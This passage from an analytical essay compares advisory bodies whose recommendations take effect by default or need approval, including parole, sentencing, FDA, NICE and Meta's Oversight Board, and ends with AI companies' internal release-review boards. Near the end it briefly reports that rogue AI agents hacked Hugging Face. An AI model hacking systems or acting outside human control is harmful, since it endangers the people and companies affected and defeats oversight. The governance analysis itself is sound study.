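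The President was to nominate the board's 15 members and the Senate was to confirm them, but no president ever nominated anyone. Opponents said the board would ration care, although the law forbade this, and doctors' groups feared it would cut their fees. Costs grew slowly enough that the duty to propose savings never arose, so nominating members would have meant a bitter Senate fight over a board with nothing yet to do.

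The savings mechanism could operate even if the board's seats were empty, because Congress had required the health secretary to write any mandatory proposal that the board failed to make. A political appointee would then do the experts' job, so supporters of repeal could warn of both an unelected board and a single official with the same powers. The House voted for repeal by 307 to 111 in November 2017, and Congress abolished the board in a budget law the following February.

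The veterans' facilities commission failed at an earlier stage. In 2018 Congress applied the base-closure model to the Department of Veterans Affairs' hospitals and clinics, providing for a nine-member commission to review the department's list.

The department published its proposals in March 2022, before the Senate had confirmed the commissioners who would decide on them, so legislators could already see which local hospitals might close. Twelve senators from both parties ended the process in June by announcing that they would not support the nominees. They argued that the plan would harm veterans in rural areas.

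The veterans' law protected a final list in the same way as the base-closure law, but senators stopped the process before there was a final list. They did not confirm the commissioners, which kept every hospital open without a recorded vote on any of them. Congress could have prevented this by requiring the Senate to fill the commission before the department released its list.

### A commission without a quorum

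The US Sentencing Commission has seven voting members and needs four votes to change the guidelines. It had too few members to do so from January 2019 until August 2022, when the Senate confirmed all seven. President Trump had nominated candidates in 2018 and 2020, but the Senate did not confirm them.

The existing guidelines stayed in force, so the courts could keep using them, but problems arose where the surrounding law had changed. In December 2018 Congress let federal prisoners ask a judge directly for early release on grounds such as serious illness. Until then only the prison authorities could make the request, and the Commission's policy statement was still written for requests from them.

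The Commission could not update its statement, even when requests surged during the pandemic. Most appeals courts decided that the old statement did not bind judges when prisoners applied for themselves, but one held that it did. Prisoners with similar illnesses therefore faced different rules in different parts of the country until a new statement took effect in November 2023.

The Commission seems to have lost its members through neglect, not because anyone wanted to stop a particular guideline. Its guideline changes take effect without action by Congress, but it shuts down if the Senate doesn't confirm new members.

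### How England and Wales changed the default

The Sentencing Council for England and Wales, created by a 2009 law, used to be able to issue binding guidelines on its own authority, though it had to consult ministers and Parliament's justice committee. The Lord Chancellor (the minister of justice) and the Lord or Lady Chief Justice (the head of the judiciary) must agree on its members and can remove a member only for incapacity or misbehaviour.

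On 5 March 2025 the Council published a guideline on when judges should order a pre-sentence report. Probation officers write these reports about an offender's circumstances to help a judge choose between prison and a sentence in the community. The guideline listed groups for whom a report would normally be necessary, including women, young adults, pregnant offenders and people from ethnic, cultural or faith minorities. The guideline was due to take effect on 1 April.

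Robert Jenrick, the opposition's justice spokesman, called this "two-tier" justice. The Lord Chancellor, Shabana Mahmood, agreed that the list was wrong and asked the Council to reconsider. She argued that offenders should be equal before the law, and that politicians who answer to voters should decide whether to treat groups differently. A judge who learns more about an offender from a report may be more willing to avoid prison, though a report does not guarantee a lighter sentence.

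The Council's chair, Lord Justice William Davis, replied that a report only gives the judge information, and that judges would still decide each sentence on the facts of the case. The Council had also consulted publicly on the guideline under the previous government. Davis objected on principle to ministers dictating guidelines, because the state prosecutes offenders and should not also decide their punishment.

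The Council refused to change the text, and Mahmood announced that she would legislate. The Council paused the guideline on 31 March, hours before it was due to start. The government introduced its bill the next day, and it became law on 19 June. The Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act 2025 bars guidelines on pre-sentence reports from referring to personal characteristics such as race, religion or cultural background. Judges can still order a report for any individual who needs one.

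Parliament then changed the Council's general powers. Under sections 19 and 20 of the Sentencing Act 2026, the Council needs the Lord Chancellor's approval for its annual business plan, and the consent of both the Lord Chancellor and the Lady Chief Justice to issue a guideline. The Act received royal assent on 22 January 2026, but its sections have different starting dates, so these requirements may have taken effect later.

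Supporters of the new rule say a guideline can amount to policy, and that someone accountable to Parliament should agree to it. Requiring the Chief Justice's consent as well stops a minister from imposing a guideline on the judges. Opponents say the rule gives a politician lasting power over how courts sentence, including on subjects where newspapers demand severe sentences and the evidence is against them.

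The events of 2025 weaken the case for the change. A British government with a secure majority can pass a short law quickly, and this law took 79 days. Parliament already had a workable override, and using it required ministers to defend their position in public debate. Under the approval rule, a minister can stop a guideline by not signing it. The Council may also drop a proposal before publication if it expects a refusal, and the public would then never learn that a minister had influenced it.

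### Which protections would have helped

Fixed terms did not protect the Task Force's leaders. Members serve for four years, but unless the law also limits dismissal, a term sets only the latest date by which a member must leave. The Supreme Court said in *Braidwood* that Congress must explicitly limit removal to good cause, and that the word "independent" is not enough.

Congress could protect members from dismissal at will while leaving the secretary free to block individual grades. The majority relied on an earlier case about patent judges, who were inferior officers because a superior could review their decisions, even though nobody could dismiss them at will. A secretary who disliked a grade would then have to block it openly and take the blame. The protection might not last, because the Court has been cutting back limits on dismissing agency heads since 2020. A determined government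 that cannot easily remove members may also change the law instead, as in England, where Mahmood could not simply replace the Council.

Staggered terms are meant to stop one official from choosing most of a body at once, but they work only if someone fills each seat on time. With 16 members serving four years, about four seats should open each year, so a secretary would need two years to choose half the panel. Kennedy chose half in one day because he had left expired seats empty and dismissed the leaders.

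Letting members stay until a successor takes office keeps a body working when officials neglect to fill its seats. Sentencing commissioners can already stay on, but only until the end of the next session of Congress. Without that limit, the Commission would probably have kept its quorum. The rule does not protect members from dismissal. It also lets an official keep a favored member in office indefinitely by never naming a successor, and that member then serves at the official's pleasure.

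Such a rule would have helped the WTO less than its members might hope. Appellate Body judges already stayed on after their terms ended to finish appeals they had begun, and this practice became one of the American grievances. Letting judges stay for years without any government's renewed consent would have strengthened the complaint that they had escaped control.

Requiring more people to agree to an appointment makes it harder to pack a body with allies but easier to leave it empty. One person can fill the Task Force quickly, but can also choose allies. Under the WTO's rule, no government can pack the Appellate Body, but any government can empty it by blocking appointments. Senate confirmation falls between the two, and it failed for both the veterans' commission and the Sentencing Commission.

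Making appointments binding by default could ease that trade-off. An outside panel would name a candidate for each empty seat, and the candidate would take office after, say, 60 days unless the decision-maker rejected them with written reasons. A limit on rejections would prevent the decision-maker from refusing everyone. In the United States, the Appointments Clause probably rules this out for officers, since a private panel cannot appoint them, but the scheme could work for purely advisory bodies and in other countries.

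Legislators should decide in advance who will do a body's work if it cannot act. Handing the work to the decision-maker, as the Medicare law did, rewards whoever leaves the seats empty. It would be safer to let the remaining members act with a smaller quorum, or to give the task to an official the decision-maker does not control.

Members also need some control over their own work. The Task Force depends on an agency within HHS for its meetings and evidence reviews, and that agency has lost about 80 per cent of its staff, according to the senators' letter to Kennedy. A law could let any five members call a meeting, guarantee a budget for evidence reviews, and require the department to publish the members' text alongside any version it has edited.

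## What acceptance and override rates show

Congress has rejected sentencing amendments only once since 1987, and WTO members have never voted down a ruling. An override rate measures only how the decision-maker responded to the recommendations it received. It can be low for quite different reasons, so a low rate doesn't prove that the experts are in charge.

### Three ways to have no overrides

The decision-maker may defer to the body, letting through recommendations he or she would not have chosen. The two may already agree, in which case the decision would have been much the same without the body. Or the body may recommend what the decision-maker will tolerate instead of what its members think is right.

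Suppose a panel of scientists recommends how far to cut this year's fishing catch, and the cut takes effect unless the minister replaces it. Choosing alone, the minister would cut the catch by 10 per cent. The minister counts each percentage point above that as 1 unit of harm and the burden of an override as 8 units, so will accept any cut of up to 18 per cent. The scientists think the fish need a cut of 60 per cent, but they know the minister's limit and recommend 18 per cent.

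The table compares that panel with two others that also have no overrides. In the first row, the minister trusts the scientists enough to accept whatever they recommend.

| Why there are no overrides | Cut the panel wants | Cut it recommends | Cut the minister would choose alone | Difference the panel makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister defers | 60% | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| They agree anyway | 12% | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
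| The panel trims | 60% | 18% | 10% | 8 points |

If the panel had asked for the 60 per cent cut it wanted, the minister would have overridden it and cut the catch by only 10 per cent. By trimming its recommendation, the panel gained 8 of the remaining 50 percentage points. Trimming therefore made sense for the panel, and in this case a higher override rate would have meant less influence. The public lost out because it never learned that the scientists think the fish are in serious trouble.

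A change of minister can help show whether overrides were rare because the panel trimmed its recommendations to suit the minister or because the minister agreed with them. If the panel was trimming, it should send bolder recommendations to a more sympathetic minister, and the override rate should stay near zero. If the old minister agreed with the panel, a less sympathetic one will start overriding it, at least until the panel adjusts. Drafts and minutes can also show what members wanted before they considered what the minister would accept.

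Acceptance rates for purely advisory bodies have the same weakness. They also leave out cases where no one sought advice, and a decision-maker who does not want advice can often avoid asking for it.

### Moves to open prison in England and Wales

The Parole Board of England and Wales decides whether many prisoners are safe to release, and no minister can overrule it. It also advises on whether people serving life and other indefinite sentences should move to an open prison, which has lighter security and lets some of them out for short periods. The Justice Secretary makes that decision. In 2024/25 the Board directed 3,872 releases and recommended 501 moves to open prisons.

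For years, ministers and their officials accepted nearly all of this advice. The figures to 2023 come from a minister's answer to Parliament (Dakin 2024, *Prisoners*). Those in the last row are sums of the monthly counts in a later answer (Richards 2026, *Prisoners' Transfers*).

| Period | Recommendations decided | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 612 | 97% |
| 2020 | 644 | 96% |
| 2021 | 570 | 94% |
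| 2022 | 255 | 39% |
| 2023 | 519 | 50% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 534 | 77% |

Until June 2022, the department's written policy was to accept a recommendation unless the Board had relied on inaccurate information or had gone against the clear advice of report writers without explaining why. The Justice Secretary, Dominic Raab, then changed the policy to accept a recommendation only where the prisoner was unlikely to abscond, time in an open prison was essential, and the move would not undermine public confidence in criminal justice. Acceptance fell from over 90 per cent to 19 per cent, according to the Board's chief executive (French, 2025, *Evidence session on 1 July 2025*).

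The wording of the test cannot explain all of that fall. Some prisoners had received a recommendation before the change but were still waiting for the department's answer, and officials were supposed to judge them by the old test. Peter Dawson of the Prison Reform Trust, a charity, reports in *Parole – who's making the rules?* that officials rejected 109 of these recommendations and accepted 14. The Board had already given its advice, so a change in its standards could not be the cause. No minister was involved in any of the refusals, and Dawson asked whether officials had received an instruction. They may not have needed one, because the old policy also let them refuse if the case for a move was not "wholly persuasive", and they could apply that wording much more strictly.

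The department also stopped asking for advice in many cases. Under the new test, officials considered referring 69 prisoners to the Board before the end of their minimum terms and referred only eight, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2022). The other 61 do not appear in any acceptance rate. If the department had decided as many recommendations in 2022 as in 2021 and accepted 39 per cent, about 220 prisoners would have moved. In fact 99 did, down from 534 in 2021. Some of the shortfall was delay, because the department had a backlog at the end of the year.

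Acceptance rose again after July 2023, when Raab's successor, Alex Chalk, dropped the public confidence requirement and the requirement that a move be essential. Prisoners had also challenged refusals in court, and French says many of them won. Officials now need evidence to justify rejecting a recommendation, but they still accept fewer than before 2022. In 2024/25 they accepted 82 per cent of recommendations for people serving life, but just over two-thirds for people serving imprisonment for public protection, an indefinite sentence that Parliament abolished in 2012, but only for new cases.

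In 2024/25 the government asked the Board to reconsider eight of its binding decisions and succeeded in two, while rejecting 122 of its recommendations for open prison. This is partly because reconsideration requires a legal or procedural flaw, whereas officials can reject advice because they weigh the evidence differently. The gap still gives some idea of how much easier it is to reject advice than to contest a decision, even when the same Board has assessed the same kind of prisoner.

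### Drug committees in the United States

The FDA can ask a committee of outside experts to vote on whether to approve a drug, but the vote is not binding. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023), Daval, Teng and colleagues compared 298 votes between 2010 and 2021 with what the FDA had done by November 2022. The agency had gone against 12 per cent of the votes. In 20 of the 25 disagreements over new drugs, the FDA approved the drug after the committee had voted against it.

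That makes the FDA look more lenient than its advisers, but it looks stricter if one counts a year after each vote. At that point, it had not yet approved 22 drugs that the committees supported, and had approved only eight that they opposed. It later approved more drugs from both groups. Among approved drugs, approval typically came 700 days after a no vote, compared with 74 days after a yes vote. New evidence had often emerged by the time the FDA approved a drug that a committee had opposed, so many of these approvals did not really reject the committee's advice. The FDA seldom asked a committee to review a drug again, but it did so for six drugs that had lost their first vote. The committee supported all six, and the FDA approved them.

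An earlier study of votes from 2008 to 2015, with a one-year cutoff, found that the FDA disagreed with its advisory committees in 22 per cent of cases. According to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), the FDA was stricter than the committee after 23 per cent of favourable votes and more lenient after 19 per cent of unfavourable ones.

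Daval and colleagues suggest that the FDA's decisions may match its committees' advice because the committees persuade it, or because members correctly predict what it will do. The FDA might also choose members who favour the decision it wants. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that about half the participants in those years were temporary members, which gives the FDA some room to do this. The FDA's actions matched the temporary members' majority view in 87.5 per cent of cases and the permanent members' in 80.7 per cent. This gap could easily be chance, so the figures are weak evidence of stacking.

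The FDA also chooses which drugs to send to a committee. The number of committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. More than half of the drugs newly approved in 2010 had gone before a committee, compared with only 6 per cent in 2021. The FDA kept agreeing with its committees at a high rate, even as it made far more of its decisions without them.

In 2025 the FDA went against three of seven advisory committee votes (43 per cent), compared with 16 per cent from 2020 to 2024. The counts are from the investment bank Jefferies, as reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. With only seven votes, three or more disagreements would occur by chance in about one year out of 11 even if the true rate were still 16 per cent. The disagreements also had no consistent direction, as the FDA approved two drugs that the committees had opposed and rejected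 one that they had supported.

The fall in meetings is harder to explain by chance. The number fell by 65 per cent from 2024 to 2025, and the drug committees then went about nine months without meeting, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought* (2026). George Tidmarsh, the head of the drug centre, had said in September 2025 that he did not think meetings on individual drugs were needed. Another senior official complained that the meetings were slow and costly, that some panellists did not read the material, and that companies put great effort into choosing the speakers. Some of those complaints may be fair, but they support improving the meetings as much as ending them.

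Meetings resumed in spring 2026, and more followed after the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms* reports that the committee on gene therapy had only four standing members by July, so the FDA had to find others for each meeting.

Two decisions that summer and autumn show that a single acceptance or rejection can reveal little. BioSpace's *AstraZeneca’s SERD pill overcomes adcomm defeat to win FDA nod* reports that the FDA approved the breast cancer drug camizestrant after a committee voted 6 to 3 against it. Members had objected that one trial was too little evidence for switching patients to a new drug before their cancer had grown. The FDA relied on the same trial, in which the drug cut the risk of death or worsening disease by 56 per cent. The agency and the committee disagreed less about the results than about how much evidence a change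 in treatment requires.

In the other case, the FDA followed the committee's advice. Its review team had decided to reject a melanoma treatment from Replimune for the third time, but a senior official overruled the team and approved the treatment, relying heavily on the committee's 10 to 3 vote in favour (BioSpace's *Replimune’s melanoma drug would have been rejected again*). An acceptance rate counts this as the agency following outside advice, but one part of the agency was also using that advice to overrule another.

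Political superiors may want a particular result before the committee meets. In July an FDA panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, which Health Secretary Kennedy favours, despite little evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). If the FDA follows that vote, the acceptance rate will rise, but it will be hard to credit the panel with the decision.

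The people who receive the advice have also kept changing. At least ten people held the top posts in the FDA's two main review centres between the start of 2025 and May 2026 (BioSpace, *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*). The agency got another acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, on 1 December 2026 (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). This turnover makes it hard for a committee to learn what the agency will accept, which at least makes it harder to tailor its advice to the agency's preferences.

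Acceptance has depended heavily on who receives the advice, as it has with open prisons in England. The FDA's committees and the Parole Board had no formal power over these decisions.

### NICE and the duty to pay

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the English health service. When it began work in 1999, local health bodies could ignore its findings. Since January 2002 they have had to pay for treatments it recommends, usually within three months. Research on this change is less helpful than one would hope for understanding what happens when advice becomes binding.

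In *What's the Evidence that NICE Guidance Has Been Implemented?* (2004), Trevor Sheldon and colleagues studied guidance that NICE had issued before the duty to pay began. They tracked prescriptions and operations over time and examined the records of more than 6,000 patients. Use of the obesity drug orlistat and of some taxanes, a class of cancer drugs, rose in line with the guidance. Use of hearing aids, artificial hips, implanted defibrillators and some kinds of keyhole surgery did not change. Guidance worked best where doctors already supported it, the evidence was convincing and it added no unfunded costs.

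The duty to pay removed only the last of these obstacles. In 2004 the government's cancer director, Mike Richards, found that use of cancer drugs approved by NICE still varied widely around the country. He mainly blamed shortages of staff and facilities and differences in doctors' habits. A second review, in 2006, found that use had risen and the differences had narrowed. That may have been a delayed effect of the duty, but use of a good new drug tends to grow anyway, and the reviews put pressure on hospitals that lagged.

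Neither study isolates the effect of the 2002 rule. Sheldon's team looked at older guidance and Richards looked at a period when the duty already applied, so neither compared similar treatments under the two rules. But their findings show that the duty binds the organisation that pays. A doctor still has to prescribe the drug, and a hospital still needs a nurse and a chair for the patient who receives it.

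Ministers have gained more control over what NICE recommends. NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, each equal to one year of life in full health. For two decades it normally considered a medicine good value if it cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In 2025 the government agreed to raise that range to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a deal with the United States on drug prices and tariffs. According to Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026), ministers had no legal power to order the change, so they amended NICE's regulations to allow ministers to set the threshold. The amendment was due to take effect on 24 March 2026.

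The power lets ministers lower NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold as well as raise it, as the government's *Impact assessment NICE regulations cost effectiveness threshold* explains. NICE no longer has to consult the public about a change in its methods that a minister has ordered. Most of those who commented on removing this requirement opposed it. The health department replied that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a decision that belonged to the elected government (The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government to implement changes to NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* (2026)).

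The government has a good argument about the threshold itself. Scientists can estimate how many years of life a drug adds, but how much the public should pay for each year is a question about priorities, and voters can reasonably expect a minister to answer it. The danger is that ministers will hear from drug companies and foreign governments more often than from the patients whose care is cut to pay for the drugs.

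NICE already recommends 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluates, and it should recommend three to five more a year at the new threshold, according to Healthcare Management's *Government confirms changes to NICE's cost-effectiveness thresholds*. The health service will have to pay for those too. By changing the threshold, ministers have changed the outcome for borderline medicines without overriding any recommendations.

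### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, set up an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about what people may post. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. Both often appear in the same decision, so the Board comes close to a test of how binding and non-binding outputs from the same body compare.

In a 2023 Cambodian case, the Board ruled that Facebook must remove a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta took down the video, as the ruling required, but declined to suspend the accounts.

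The Oversight Board made 53 binding decisions in 2024, of which 32 were full rulings, two were urgent ones and 19 were summary decisions (*Meta H2 2024 Bi-Annual Report*). Summary decisions cover posts on which Meta reversed its own decision after the Board picked the case (Oversight Board, *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*). Meta therefore changed course before a ruling in more than a third of the decisions. Counting compliance with rulings misses these reversals, which may be among the Board's most useful effects.

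Meta had responded to 326 policy recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). The number it is said to have carried out varies by source. A year earlier, Meta said it had committed to or was still assessing 80 per cent of the 292 recommendations it had received by then. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that Meta has implemented 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations, but does not explain who measured this or how.

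Meta's categories include carrying out a recommendation in part and "work Meta already does" (Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*), so a recommendation can count as a success on Meta's list even though it changed nothing. The Board keeps a separate tally, which distinguishes changes that published information confirms from changes that Meta merely reports (Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*). The Board's tally is the better measure, although the Board also has an interest in appearing influential.

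Critics say that Meta carries out the recommendations that suit it and makes its largest decisions without the Board. The events of January 2025 support this criticism. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, and the Board could respond only afterwards. In April, the Board called the changes hasty and made 17 recommendations about them, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

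That November, Meta did ask the Board what to consider in extending community notes, the user comments that had replaced the fact-checkers, to other countries. The Board replied in March 2026 that Meta should keep the notes out of some places, including repressive states and countries at war, and doubted that they could be the main defence against false claims. But Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, points out that the Board did not tell Meta to stop the expansion. The Board may have thought that conditions were the right answer, or that they were the most Meta would accept, but its published opinion does not show which.

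Meta also pays for the Board, which gives members a reason to soften their recommendations. In spring 2026 the company considered abandoning the Board, then added $13 million to keep it going through 2028 (CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*). But Meta kept funding the Board even after it bluntly criticized the 2025 overhaul.

### What a sound comparison needs

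To measure a default's effect, researchers need the same body handling the same kind of case under two rules. Maryland's parole cases come close, but the governor was so opposed to release that the new default had little chance to change outcomes. The Oversight Board issues both binding rulings and non-binding recommendations, but removing a video is a much smaller change than rewriting a global policy, so Meta would probably comply with more of the rulings even if neither were binding.

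A government could run a better test on routine decisions, such as a year's minor updates to technical standards. Half the updates, chosen at random, would take effect after 60 days unless the minister objected, and the other half would need the minister's signature. Any large difference in how many took effect would then come from the default. Few people would accept random assignment for decisions about prisoners, where much more is at stake than in a standard for drainpipe widths.

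Researchers also need to know how many cases never reached the advisory body because officials chose not to refer them. Officials could publish this number regularly, but the Ministry of Justice disclosed it only when the Prison Reform Trust asked. Trimming is harder to detect. A body could record what its members would recommend if they had the final say, and publish the record some years later. Members might still hold back, but a gap between that record and their actual recommendations would be good evidence of trimming.

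A high compliance rate is useful only if the recommendations are good. In *Population-Health Impact of New Drugs* (2024), Huseyin Naci and colleagues estimated that the drugs NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 gave patients 3.75 million extra QALYs at an added cost of £75 billion. By their estimate, the same money spent on existing health services would have produced about 5 million. On these figures, following NICE's recommendations left the population less healthy than it could have been.

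The result depends on how one counts the benefit of drugs that become cheap once their patents expire, and on an estimate that existing services produce a QALY for about £15,000. Economists dispute that estimate, but if it is even roughly right, the 2026 increase moved the threshold in the wrong direction.

Fewer than one in 200 prisoners released by the Parole Board are convicted of a serious new offence within three years, according to the Board's then chief executive in the Prison Reform Trust's *Parole chief warns fewer prisoners are getting tested* (2023). This is reassuring about the prisoners the Board released, but it doesn't measure how many of those it kept in could have been released safely. A board that released almost nobody could have an even better record. The bail research described earlier goes further, because it compares judges' overrides with what an algorithm would have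 done.

Daval and colleagues measured only whether the FDA followed its drug committees' votes, not what happened to patients. A useful next step would be to compare how often drugs approved after a no vote and drugs approved after a yes vote later needed a serious safety warning or left the market. The Oversight Board's effect on users is also hard to judge. Meta reports that more people now receive an explanation when it removes their posts at a government's request, a change that followed the Board's advice, but this is Meta's own figure for one narrow result.

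The English open-prison cases allow an unusually good comparison, because the 109 prisoners whom officials turned down after June 2022 had been recommended under the same test as prisoners who moved to open prisons a few months earlier. Researchers could compare how long each group stayed in prison and how many returned after release. Serious new offences are too rare to show a difference in a group of 109, but delays and returns to prison are common enough to compare.

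## Review boards inside AI companies

Before a large AI company releases a new model, its staff test whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, executives or internal committees then decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and the model stays unreleased if they do nothing. At OpenAI, a committee of directors can also stop a release that executives have approved, but the release goes ahead if the directors do nothing.

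The directors' default matters more than the executives'. Executives want to sell products, so in the cost-of-acting model their d for a favourable recommendation is usually well above k, and they will seldom leave such a recommendation unanswered. Directors have less time and information, and are much more likely to let a decision stand because questioning it is too much trouble.

### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

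Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The leaders can also decide without hearing from the group, so it cannot "filibuster" a decision.

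The group is advisory, so leaders can release a model that it considers unsafe. If the group recommends release and leaders never respond, the model stays unreleased. The framework sets no deadline for a response and does not cover a failure to respond.

The powers of OpenAI's directors differ between documents. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Introduces New Governance Model for AI Safety Oversight* reports that rules from December 2023 let the full board overrule executives on a release. The Decoder reported that when the board's Safety and Security Committee became an oversight body in 2024, it could delay a release together with the full board. The 2025 framework lets the committee review decisions but gives the board the power to reverse them.

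State officials secured the strongest version of such a board. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose a restructuring of OpenAI's business in return for a list of commitments. One is that OpenAI's safety committee can require safeguards or halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, then chaired the four-member committee. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release.

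A halt ordered by the committee would bind the executives. Without one, their decision takes effect by default, as a draft supervisory decision does at the European Central Bank. But OpenAI's framework sets no review period between the executives' decision and the release. Senior managers brief the committee on tests of major models, though the framework does not guarantee the directors time to discuss the briefings.

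### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, staff experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development and release can proceed. The policy does not specify what happens if they disagree or do not respond.

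They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that directors appointed by the Trust now form a majority of the board. The Trust therefore mainly influences who sits on the board, and it has no general power to approve releases.

The one exception applies when a company's decision to go ahead gives "a major role" to the argument that its model adds little danger because competitors' models are already as dangerous. Both the board and the Trust must then expressly approve the Risk Report. Their silence counts as a refusal, so this is a rare case in which inaction by directors favours caution.

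The exception depends on someone deciding that the argument played a major role. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February version, describes the trigger more broadly, as a decision based partly on such reasoning. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for interpreting the policy, and so would probably judge whether their own approval was enough.

Anthropic also plans to let outsiders review its Risk Reports. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request such a review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and have 30 days to comment publicly. The executives have normally made their decision by the time the reviewers receive the report, and the policy does not require the executives to wait for the reviewers or follow their advice.

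### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind and Microsoft both use approval rules. Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, if a model reaches certain thresholds of dangerous ability, the company can make it generally available only after an internal governance body accepts the argument that it is safe. Under Microsoft's framework of February 2025, staff send a recommendation to executive officers or their delegates, who decide whether to approve it.

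Both companies also have older committees with a wider remit. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier) describes them as they stood in 2023. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee oversaw its human rights policy and had played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Microsoft's Aether Committee, with 20 members, advised the company's leaders on AI. Neither description includes a power to block a product.

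The table compares the arrangements at the four companies.

| Who recommends or decides first | Who can approve or stop it | If they do nothing | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | No release | Advisory |
| OpenAI's executives | Board's safety committee or full board | Release goes ahead | Binding by default |
| Anthropic's staff experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated, but plans need their decision | Approval-required |
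| Anthropic's executives, if they rely on competitors' risks | Board and Trust, which must both approve | The report remains unapproved | Approval-required |
| Google DeepMind's staff | Internal governance body | No general release | Approval-required |
| Microsoft's staff | Executive officers or delegates | No release | Approval-required |

### Boards that companies bypassed or lost

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for serious risks before public release. In June 2024 The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Kokotajlo had heard this from others, and a Microsoft spokesman told the newspaper at the time that the tests had not used OpenAI's models.

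Keach Hagey, a journalist who wrote a 2025 biography of OpenAI's chief executive, also reports that Microsoft skipped the approval. Hagey writes that OpenAI's directors learned about it from an employee, not from executives. If so, the approval rule failed because Microsoft had a working model and could start the test without the board's help, whereas a parole board's decision can take effect only if prison staff release the prisoner.

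Nine of the 11 members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned in June 2022 after the company announced plans to put Taser-equipped drones in schools. Schuett and colleagues write that Axon had not consulted the board first, but the members who resigned said they had begged the company to hold back, so they evidently had some warning. Most of the board had recently advised against even a small trial of such drones with police.

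Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said the announcement was meant to start a public discussion, and paused the project. So the two sides disagreed about how far Axon had committed itself. The board had no veto, but its members achieved more by resigning, which they could do only once, than by advising.

Google's outside council on AI lasted even less time. Google closed it one week after announcing it, following protests over two members. Employees had petitioned for their removal, and another member had publicly resigned.

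A company can also reorganise the staff who supply a board with evidence. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. A spokesperson said in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* that OpenAI had earlier put all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group. The advisory group's formal role did not depend on the Preparedness team, but the quality of its advice depends on whoever now runs the tests.

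### The Astra delay

That same month, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. It had concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. Rogue AI agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but OpenAI said Astra was not involved.

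On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the company had not previously paused any development over safety concerns. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and announced stronger safeguards for the release.

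OpenAI's announcement of the pause does not identify who ordered it, so it is poor evidence for or against any particular board, but it is better evidence for setting thresholds in advance. The framework already required a model at the Critical level to have adequate safeguards during development, not just before release. Once the company accepted that Astra might be at that level, continuing as before would have broken its own published rule. Executives still had to apply the threshold to their own product, and did so here at considerable expense.

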